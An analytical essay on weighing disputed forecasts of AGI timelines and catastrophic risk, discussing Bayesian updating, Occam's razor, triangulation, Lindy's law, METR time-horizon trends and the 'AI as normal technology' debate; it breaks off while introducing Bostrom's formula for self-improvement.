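# Simplicity and triangulation as methods for judging disputed forecasts about advanced AI

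## What is disputed, and how simplicity and triangulation are meant to help

People who forecast advanced AI try to predict when AI systems will reach some level of ability and how that will affect people. The level they most often name is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI able to do most of the cognitive work that people do, though each forecaster defines it differently. Governments, companies and research funders act on these forecasts, and they must make most of their decisions before anyone can check which forecasts were right. The forecasters disagree by decades on timing and by a factor of hundreds on the risk of catastrophe. People who have to choose between the forecasts often use two old rules of reasoning: prefer the simpler hypothesis (Occam's razor), and trust what different sources agree on (triangulation).

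### How far apart the forecasts are

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecast the arrival of what they call the automated coder, the point at which a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, gave Kokotajlo's median as mid-2028 and Lifland's as mid-2030. (A median here is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened.) In June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median of 2050 for AGI, from a standing panel of AI experts.

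Part of that twenty-year gap exists because the forecasts are about different events. The automated coder replaces one profession inside one kind of company. The panel's AGI has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Someone could consistently expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2050.

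The median date of 2050 is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Under that condition, the forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065. A forecaster who held the median answers of 80% and 2050 would give AGI by 2050 a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5). The panel's superforecasters, people selected for their accurate record on short-range questions, gave 2047 under the same condition.

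Much disagreement remains even when forecasters define their terms. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expected AGI in five to ten years in December 2025, and in two to three years by October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his standard for AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities, and his proposed test is whether a system trained only on knowledge up to 1911 could derive general relativity by itself. That standard is hardly easier to meet than the panel's, yet he expects AI to meet it about two decades sooner. In late November, Inc. Russia reported that his co-founder Shane Legg had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

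A large survey of published AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts falls between these dates. The group collected the answers in December 2024 and released them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 1,580 respondents gave a 50% chance that, by 2042, machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2016 round, the date was 2061. Only about one in ten invited researchers replied, and those at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

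On risk the numbers spread further still. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites one study in which a sceptical group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25, a ratio of 250. (The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, gives 0.12% and 20% in its own abstract, a ratio nearer 170.)

Newer estimates fall between those of the two groups, but the disagreement remains. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, September 2026) reports that its expert panel gave a median chance of 5% that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Four leading AI models gave a median of 12.3% on a similar question. The AI Impacts respondents gave a median of 10% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A quarter of them answered 1% or less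 and a quarter answered 25% or more, and Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field cannot agree on anything. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Harford (2026) uses that remark as the starting point for *The problem with P(doom)*.

These outcomes also differ, since a catastrophe that kills one person in ten would leave most people alive. Disputes about timing and risk are connected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave that catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. So someone who changes their mind about how soon advanced AI will arrive should probably also revise their estimate of the risk.

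### Why waiting does not settle it

A well-tried way to decide which forecasters to trust is to check their predictions against what happened. According to Harford, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked forecasters to tie each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline, then waited for the results. This works well over many questions. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events and about seventy of them happen, that is evidence that her 70% forecasts are reliable.

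AGI will arrive only once, if at all, and if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Lohn contrasts AI catastrophe with cyber intrusions, which happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics. He separates randomness (not knowing which face of a die will come up) from ignorance (not knowing what is written on the faces), and argues that most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance. Observing outcomes would remove that ignorance, but there are none to observe.

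A forecast for 2050 cannot be checked in time to inform a law that parliament must pass or reject this year, so forecasters substitute questions that can be answered sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The medians fell between three and four hours. A preview of an Anthropic model reached three hours and six minutes in May, with more than seven months left, which suggests that the panel was too cautious about software. The result is much weaker evidence about what will happen to other desk jobs by 2050, and people disagree about how much weaker.

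Good track records have the same problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still have to learn how this success declines on other kinds of questions. The same doubt applies to superforecasters, since someone who is excellent at predicting next year's elections may be no better than other people at predicting events at the end of the century.

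Forecasters also need to decide what to score. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) argue in *Forecasting AI Progress* that a forecasting target usually has to be well specified and possible to evaluate unambiguously to be useful. Computer chess had such a target. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the best human player in 1997. Human-level machine intelligence has no comparable rating, and forecasts of it vary with the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked researchers about the automation of every occupation, rather than every task, the date by which they gave even odds moved from 2042 to 2098. Some forecasters give no definition at all. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone will be able to grade such forecasts, points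 out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining the term.

It may already be too late for researchers to agree on whether AGI has arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists and 3.9% that nobody can achieve it. Waiting until a forecast's deadline passes will not settle the disagreement between those two groups.

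Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, call a situation like this deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. The parties to the AI dispute disagree about all three. Some model AI as a rising curve and others as a technology that firms adopt slowly; their probabilities differ 250-fold; and they do not agree on how much present benefit a small chance of extinction should outweigh. Pilditch (2024) notes in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* that a single prediction can have several irresolvable sources of uncertainty, and that these compound.

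### Where the two rules do their work

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it fairly easy to see what simplicity and triangulation can each contribute. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The credence that a hypothesis gets before one counts the evidence in question is its *prior*. For two rival hypotheses, the rule in its odds form is:

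posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival, and the posterior odds are the odds after taking that evidence into account.

Suppose the question is whether AI will automate most software work by 2030, and a new model passes a hard coding test. Say this had a 90% chance of happening if the answer is yes and a 30% chance if it is no, a likelihood ratio of 3. Someone who started at odds of 1 to 4 (a credence of 20%) moves to 3 to 4, or 43%. Someone who started at 4 to 1 (80%) moves to 12 to 1, or 92%. Both updated correctly on the same evidence, but they still disagree because they started from different odds.

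Occam's razor, which takes its name from the fourteenth-century friar William of Ockham, applies among hypotheses that fit the evidence. Imagine two curves through the same record of AI progress, one that keeps rising at its present rate and one that bends in 2028. Both match every data point so far. The evidence is then equally probable under either, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the posterior odds simply equal the prior odds. If the straight continuation is to come out ahead because it needs no extra assumption about a bend, that advantage has to be in the prior. (There is a partial exception. A very flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many possible outcomes, and so loses ground in the likelihood ratio when one particular outcome occurs. But that takes data, and the data after 2028 do not exist yet.)

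Priors can also come from a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of similar past cases, called the *reference class*. A doctor who knows that one in a hundred patients with a certain cough has pneumonia starts from 1%. For AI, it is hard to choose the reference class. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel which past developments AI's impact will resemble by 2040. On average, the experts gave a 35% probability to an impact on the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the level of the rise of humans. Each comparison suggests a different reference class, and someone who compares AI to electricity will start from a very different prior than someone who compares it to the arrival of a new dominant species. Such an arrival has happened only about once, which is too few cases to give a reliable base rate.

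Triangulation concerns the other factor in the equation, the likelihood ratio. The word comes from surveying, where surveyors locate a distant point by sighting it from two known positions. Applied to forecasts, it means checking whether sources or methods with different weaknesses give the same answer. If three sources each supply evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 27, and the person who began at 20% ends at 87%. If two of the sources copied the third, the combined ratio is still 3, and she should end at 43%. The sources look the same in both cases and differ only in how they reached their answers.

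When there is little evidence, people's conclusions depend mostly on their priors. As evidence accumulates, the combined likelihood ratio grows large enough to outweigh the priors, and people who started far apart end up close together. Moving an open-minded sceptic from the lower of the two risk estimates, 0.001 (odds of 1 to 999), to the higher, 0.25 (odds of 1 to 3), takes a combined likelihood ratio of 333. That requires six independent pieces of evidence as strong as the coding test above, since five would give only 243.

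Waiting would help much less. The sceptics' estimate implies a probability of 0.999 that the century ends without a catastrophe, and the other estimate implies 0.75, a ratio of 1.33. If no catastrophe happened, a judge who began with even odds between the two estimates would, after more than seventy years, give the sceptics' estimate a probability of 57%. With evidence this weak, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior.

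### Three ways to be agnostic, and four positions

Some people respond to this by declining to favour any forecast. This is usually called "agnosticism", a word that covers three attitudes with different consequences. An example from Lohn helps distinguish them. You are about to roll a die and have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. What is the chance of rolling a star?

You could decline to give a credence, reasoning that nobody can answer until they have seen the other sides. You could spread your credence by treating each unseen side as equally likely to have a star or not, which gives 5/12. Or you could hold a range of credences, from 1/6 (no unseen side has a star) to 4/6 (they all do). The 5/12 answer depends on an assumption you supplied yourself, even though it looks the most precise. Lohn takes the three visible sides as typical and estimates the probability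 for the same die at 1/3.

All three attitudes appear in the argument about AI. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024 and reposted by its authors in 2026, comes closest to giving no credence. It argues that estimates of extinction risk are not based on any validated model and that policymakers should not rely on them, though it does not object to quantitative forecasts in general. The expert panel's dates are an example of widely spread credence. The middle half runs from 2039 to 2065, with a one-in-five chance that the panel never agrees this century that AGI exists. Someone who treats every probability from 0.001 to 0.25 as permissible holds a range.

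It matters which of these a self-described agnostic means. Credence spread over many dates still implies a definite probability for 2030, so people can bet on it, plan with it and criticise it like any other forecast. A range of probabilities gives only a best case and a worst case. Someone who gives no credence has no probability to multiply by the stakes, and needs another way to decide.

People take four positions on these rules. Some say the simplest forecast is that the measured trends in AI ability continue, which brings AGI within years. Others say the simplest forecast is that AI behaves like earlier technologies such as electricity, and changes the economy over decades. Those who rely on triangulation favour the forecast that surveys, trend models and other sources converge on, whether or not it is the simplest. Agnostics argue that, with so little evidence, neither simplicity nor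 agreement is a good enough reason to favour any of these forecasts.

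## The case that the simplest forecast is a continuing trend

People who hold the first position expect measured AI ability to keep rising because it has risen steeply for years. The usual reply is that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, which are S-shaped curves that start out exponential and then flatten, as the case count of an epidemic does once most people have caught the disease. Both sides accept that AI progress will flatten at some point, but they disagree about who has to say when. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the burden falls on whoever claims that the curve will flatten before AI becomes dangerously capable.

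He leaves such a person two options. One is to model what drives AI progress, such as data-centre construction and better algorithms, and show where that progress will stop. He suggests that a smart engineer could have worked out that ramjets reach their limit at around 3,500 km/h, which is still the airspeed record. The other option is to treat AI as a black box, and then, he says, the default is Lindy's law, under which a process of unknown workings will last about as long again as it has so far. He counts AI scaling from 2019, which made the trend seven years old, and gives a 22% chance that it ends within another two years.

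### Where the 22% comes from

Suppose you walk past a geyser with a sign that gives the time since its last eruption, and you know nothing else about geysers. If the sign says ten minutes, an eruption within the hour seems likely. If it says 100,000 years, an eruption within the hour would mean you had arrived at the very end of a very long cycle, which is unlikely.

To put numbers on this, call the total length of the process T and the part already over t. If you arrive at a random moment, the fraction t/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The process has at least s left to run when T is at least t + s, which is the same as the fraction being no larger than t/(t + s). The chance of that is simply t/(t + s), so the chance that the process ends sooner is:

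P(ends within s) = s / (t + s)

This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. The derivation also assumes that you had no idea beforehand whether the process runs on a scale of minutes or millennia. The distribution gives 60/70, or 86%, for the first geyser and about one in 900 million for the second. A seven-year-old trend has a 2/9 chance of ending within two years, which is Alexander's 22%.

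The formula gives exactly one half when s equals t, so seven more years is the median. Alexander writes that the trend should continue for that long "on average", but the average is infinite because very long runs remain likely enough to dominate the sum. The rule also supports the trend less strongly than it first seems to, since it gives a 36% chance that the trend ends by 2030.

The answer also depends on which year you count from. Deep learning, the method behind all of today's leading systems, took off around 2012. If you count from then, the trend is 14 years old and has a 12.5% chance of ending within two years. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering, arrived in 2024. Counting from that year makes the trend two years old and raises the chance to 50%. Alexander admits that the choice of 2019 is somewhat arbitrary, and the rule gives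 no reason to prefer it to the other two dates.

The rule may not cover trends. A geyser erupts at a definite moment, whoever is watching, and the passer-by arrives by chance. But an analyst has to decide where a trend in AI ability starts and ends by judging whether the points still follow the line, and people started watching this trend because it was already long and steep. They also know a good deal about what drives it. Alexander himself says that forecasters who study the inputs think developers can keep scaling at the current rate for another few years, and he offers Lindy's law to readers who do not trust those forecasters.

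The rule is still useful as a check on confident predictions of a halt. To be 90% sure that progress will level off within two years, someone who starts from Alexander's 22% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 32, and someone who starts from 50% needs a ratio of 9. The remark that exponentials always end does not provide either, because it is equally true whether the end comes in 2028 or 2048.

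### The trend that people extrapolate

Most of these arguments are about one graph from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called the benchmark behind the graph "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR's researchers introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs, since models are usually several times faster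 than people on tasks they complete. The 50% is an average over very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and roughly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, these points lie close to a straight line. The forecast looks so simple because one number, the doubling time, describes seven years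 of progress, and the forecaster only has to assume that it stays the same.

Estimates of the doubling time differ. METR's (2026) announcement of its enlarged task suite gives 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 89 days for the period since 2024. Greenblatt's (2025) *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* used the older data and estimated about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

The choice matters for any predicted date. A full-time working month is about 167 hours, and going from 12 hours to 167 is about a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, that takes 11 months from the release of Opus 4.6, until early 2027, while at 196 days it takes just over two years, until early 2028. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which alone puts the faster date anywhere between four and 15 months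 after the release. These dates are also for tasks that the model would fail half the time. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was only about an hour, so reaching 80% success on month-long tasks would take 22 months at the fast rate and four years at the slow one.

The change of pace also affects how Lindy's law applies. Alexander says that a trend's age should be counted from the last time it changed shape, which by METR's figures was about 2024. So the fast trend was two years old when Opus 4.6 came out, and the rule gives a 32% chance that it ends within the 11 months it needs. The slow trend was seven years old and needed two more, which gives 23%. But under this rule a trend "ends" whenever its rate changes, and the last change was an acceleration. The rule doesn't predict whether a change will be a speed-up or a slowdown, so only part of the 32% is a chance of AI levelling off.

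### How well the measurements support the line

The doubling time has held up well when other people reanalysed it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in METR's human completion times, which are rough because some people failed tasks and nobody completed some of them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

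The meaning of a doubling is less clear. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They found that it mostly does, except that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but the longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours, and they see no prior reason why longer ones should follow the same line. A horizon of 167 hours is more than five times anything METR had measured. METR warned in May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable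 with that suite.

Gregory Lewis goes further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He argues that claims such as "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" need a scale on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same change in temperature, and that no measure of AI ability has this property. If he is right, a straight line on METR's graph describes task lengths, and the same progress could appear as a curve in other units of ability. That weakens the claim that a straight continuation is the simplest hypothesis about ability. It weakens a forecast of task lengths much less, and such a forecast may be enough for people who want to know when AI can do a month of programming.

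METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, and most of METR's earlier tasks were of this kind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the same caution about its own finding of an acceleration, which came from three measures concentrated in programming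 and mathematics.

Data from inside the companies give some idea of how far the trend extends to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents at OpenAI and Google can handle only much shorter research tasks than METR's graph suggests, and that their 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the graph predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* clearly shows the shorter horizon. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on this work was about three hours or less.

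It is less clear that growth is slow. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours. In October, they succeeded on 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. At a fixed success rate, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, which is at least close to METR's slower rate. So the evidence from real work mostly suggests a trend that starts lower, but it doesn't settle which of METR's two rates the trend follows.

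### Whether the curve has started to bend

The best argument for a sigmoid starts from the fact that its early part is nearly identical to an exponential. A sigmoid has the form

h = γ × eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

where γ is the ceiling and x rises steadily with time. While x is very negative, the denominator is close to 1 and h grows as γeˣ, a plain exponential. The gap between the two curves equals the share of the ceiling already reached: a sigmoid at 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential, and one at 25% is 25% below. Nobody could see a gap of 25% in a measurement whose confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. AI could be two doublings away from a permanent ceiling, and the latest point would still look as if it were on the line.

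METR declines to fit a sigmoid because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in the early data produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is an equally good reason not to rule out a ceiling. An exponential needs one fewer parameter, and statisticians have formal criteria for how much that should count, but this advantage belongs to the prior, and the measurements add little to it.

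In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a sigmoid by least squares to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at that point. METR put GPT-5, which came out two months later, at 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fitted curve's ceiling cannot have been much above four and a half hours.

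The next results exceeded the ceiling. METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December, at about 4 hours 49 minutes, but the paper's list of models stops just before it. Opus 4.6 appeared within days of the paper, at about 12 hours. METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, so the 12-hour estimate is not strictly comparable with the fitted curve, and the intervals around both estimates are wide. But even the lower bound for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

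The fit probably failed because of how the researchers measured error. They minimised squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR uses its logarithm. An error of 10% is 16 minutes on a horizon of 160 minutes but a fifth of a second on GPT-2's two seconds, so the shape of the curve depended almost entirely on the last few models. Alexander puts the paper first in what he calls a hall of fame of wrongly identified sigmoids. This is a little unfair, since Ge and colleagues wrote that they were not trying to establish a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show that a plateau fitted the data just as well, which it did for only a few weeks.

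Their second model is more interesting because it gives a reason for the plateau. It treats an AI model's ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning that developers train on top of it, each following its own sigmoid. When several such curves multiply, one can take off as another saturates, and the product keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. They estimate that the base model passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. This is the sort of model Alexander asks for, and its predictions can be checked.

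So far the evidence goes against a plateau that starts in the summer. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, up to the end of October, examining unreleased models and internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the company's index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and METR has little confidence in its conclusion about obstacles. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful, so outsiders have to take much on trust. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating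 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate.

METR attributes most of the speed-up at Anthropic to the company's use of AI in its own research. If METR is right, progress would accelerate as better AI speeds up the research, and forecasters who extend a straight line would predict too little progress because they assume a constant doubling time.

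A forecaster can also expect a slowdown without expecting a plateau. A forum post called *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about ten times a year, against about three times before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers have been rapidly raising the share of computing power that goes into reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts), and that they cannot keep doing so once the share is large. Its author still expected AGI in about three years at the median, so even a well-argued prediction of a slowdown need not lead to a late forecast.

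Alexander supports his side with two cases from outside AI. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates in various countries were about to level off, but they kept falling. The International Energy Agency's yearly World Energy Outlook kept predicting that solar installation would level off, but it kept growing. In both cases, experts who thought a trend was too extreme to last were wrong in the same direction for years.

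These cases are good evidence that people predict the end of a trend too early, but Alexander picked them because the trends continued. The same essay includes a trend that stopped, the airspeed record, and anyone who extended it from the middle of the last century would have been badly wrong. To get a base rate, one would have to collect technological trends without knowing how they ended and count how many continued, which he does not do. The two cases are also in tension with his demand for a model, since both organisations use explicit models and were still wrong.

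Recent errors in forecasts about AI itself have tended to go in his favour. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, somewhat more than the long-run trend implied. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached half of that, and she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Researchers who measured how well models do without writing out their reasoning had predicted that time horizons under this condition could exceed seven minutes by 2028. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimated that OpenAI's September 2026 model had a horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes.

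### Whether AGI needs a new paradigm

Some sceptics accept the trend but deny that it leads to AGI. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two prominent critics of large language models, hold that these models are the wrong kind of system and that AGI will require a different invention, however long the models' horizons grow. Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if they are right about language models, AGI need not be far away, though people often draw that conclusion.

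He applies Lindy's law again, this time to the wait for an invention. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so after nine years without an equally important advance, the median wait for the next one is another nine years. For something as fundamental as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years. After t years without such an advance, the chance of one in the next s years is s/(t + s), which reaches 25% when s = t/3. So a sceptic who thinks AGI needs an advance as important as the transformer should still give a 25% chance that someone finds it within three years, by about 2029. If it needs one as fundamental as deep learning, the same chance takes a little over five years, until about 2031.

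Alexander argues that even if the easy discoveries come first, fields also attract more researchers as they grow, which tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant. He adds that AI has gained researchers exceptionally fast. To the objection that a new idea takes years to become useful, he replies that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building bigger systems, and that the computing power for such systems now exists.

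His last step is more doubtful. He expects that if language models stop improving, companies will spend a few months trying other ideas they already have, and progress will then resume. Lindy's law does not support this. If language models stalled in 2028 and nobody had found a successor, it would give a median wait of 11 more years. Expecting a wait of only a few months means assuming that good alternatives already exist and that companies have ignored them because scaling still worked. That may be true, since companies have had little reason to invest in alternatives while their language models kept improving, but the essay gives no example of such an idea. Alexander also considers only the case where a single invention is missing. A sceptic who thinks AGI needs two inventions, with the second building on the first, can accept his arithmetic for each and still expect to wait for decades.

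## The case that the simplest forecast is an ordinary technology

Someone can accept every data point on METR's graph and still expect AI to change the economy slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think a "normal" technology can still be important, and Prospect reports that Narayanan expects AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, neither of which created a new species or forced countries to overhaul their laws, economies and politics.

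On this view, Occam's razor favours the slower forecast. Historians know roughly how general technologies spread, and a forecast that AI will spread the same way needs no new mechanism. A forecast of a break with history needs several extra assumptions, such as that AI will learn to do its own research, that this research will keep producing results, and that the results will affect the world before most organisations have adopted them. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor treat their worldview as almost a tautology, but they add that different people can hold contradictory worldviews that each seem tautological to those who hold them. So each camp thinks the burden of proof is on the other.

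### Why better models may change little at first

Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from progress in applications and from adoption, and expect each to move at its own speed. Narayanan's slides based on the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path into stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. METR's graph covers only this stage. Companies then build products on the method, such as a code editor with AI inside. Some people start using the products early, and society adapts to them much later.

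The electrification of factories shows why the last stage is slow. At first, owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around electric power and reorganised the work, which took decades.

Safety slows adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still ran on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Hospitals did adopt a newer tool, a sepsis predictor from the software company Epic, but it missed two thirds of cases after seeming accurate in internal tests. Self-driving cars needed more than twenty years of practice on real roads, where mistakes can kill people, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Narayanan and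 Kapoor expect the same limit on learning wherever it requires experiments on people, as in drug trials or economic policy.

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that the popularity of chatbots makes AI seem more widely used than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults three years after their release, but they were expensive, while chatbots can be free.

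### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers the essay point by point. (Scott Alexander helped write it, so his support for the fast forecast is not independent of the project's.) The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, while the boldest will set the pace. Hospitals may have no good sepsis predictor, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Another found that use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

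These surveys count anyone who uses AI at all, which is the weakness Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. The AI Futures Project replies that time spent using AI is a poor measure of its importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy out of a chatbot in one session. This is a fair point about single decisions but less convincing about productivity, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions a study in which AI made programmers slower.

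The project's better argument is that only a few kinds of adopter matter, which in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so the delays that hold back a hospital hardly apply to them. If they can automate their own research, they may reach systems that overcome the remaining obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI's effects come mainly from deployment, so their case for slow impact would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. However, they leave out military AI, one of the three areas where the AI Futures Project expects fast adoption to matter most.

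The project treats the slow progress of self-driving cars as a sign that today's AI learns inefficiently. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so driving itself doesn't take twenty years to learn. A reader who has taught people to ride motorcycles objected in the comments that learners seem to have much of the skill already, perhaps from evolution. If so, how quickly teenagers learn is poor evidence of how little data a machine could learn from.

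Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit of how well such events can be predicted. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level. The recent success of AI forecasters that Alexander reported supports the project's view, although a narrow lead over people would still fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

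The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether AI research will speed up through a sudden jump. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a gradual increase in automation, and the AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no discontinuity, because even very fast exponential growth is continuous. But the project expects AI to start improving itself in a self-reinforcing loop within two to ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor give no dates.

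### Whether AI can keep improving itself

The philosopher David Thorstad examines that loop in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate, until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that its defenders have not justified expecting such growth. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

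Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the idea widely known, gets faster growth from this model:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

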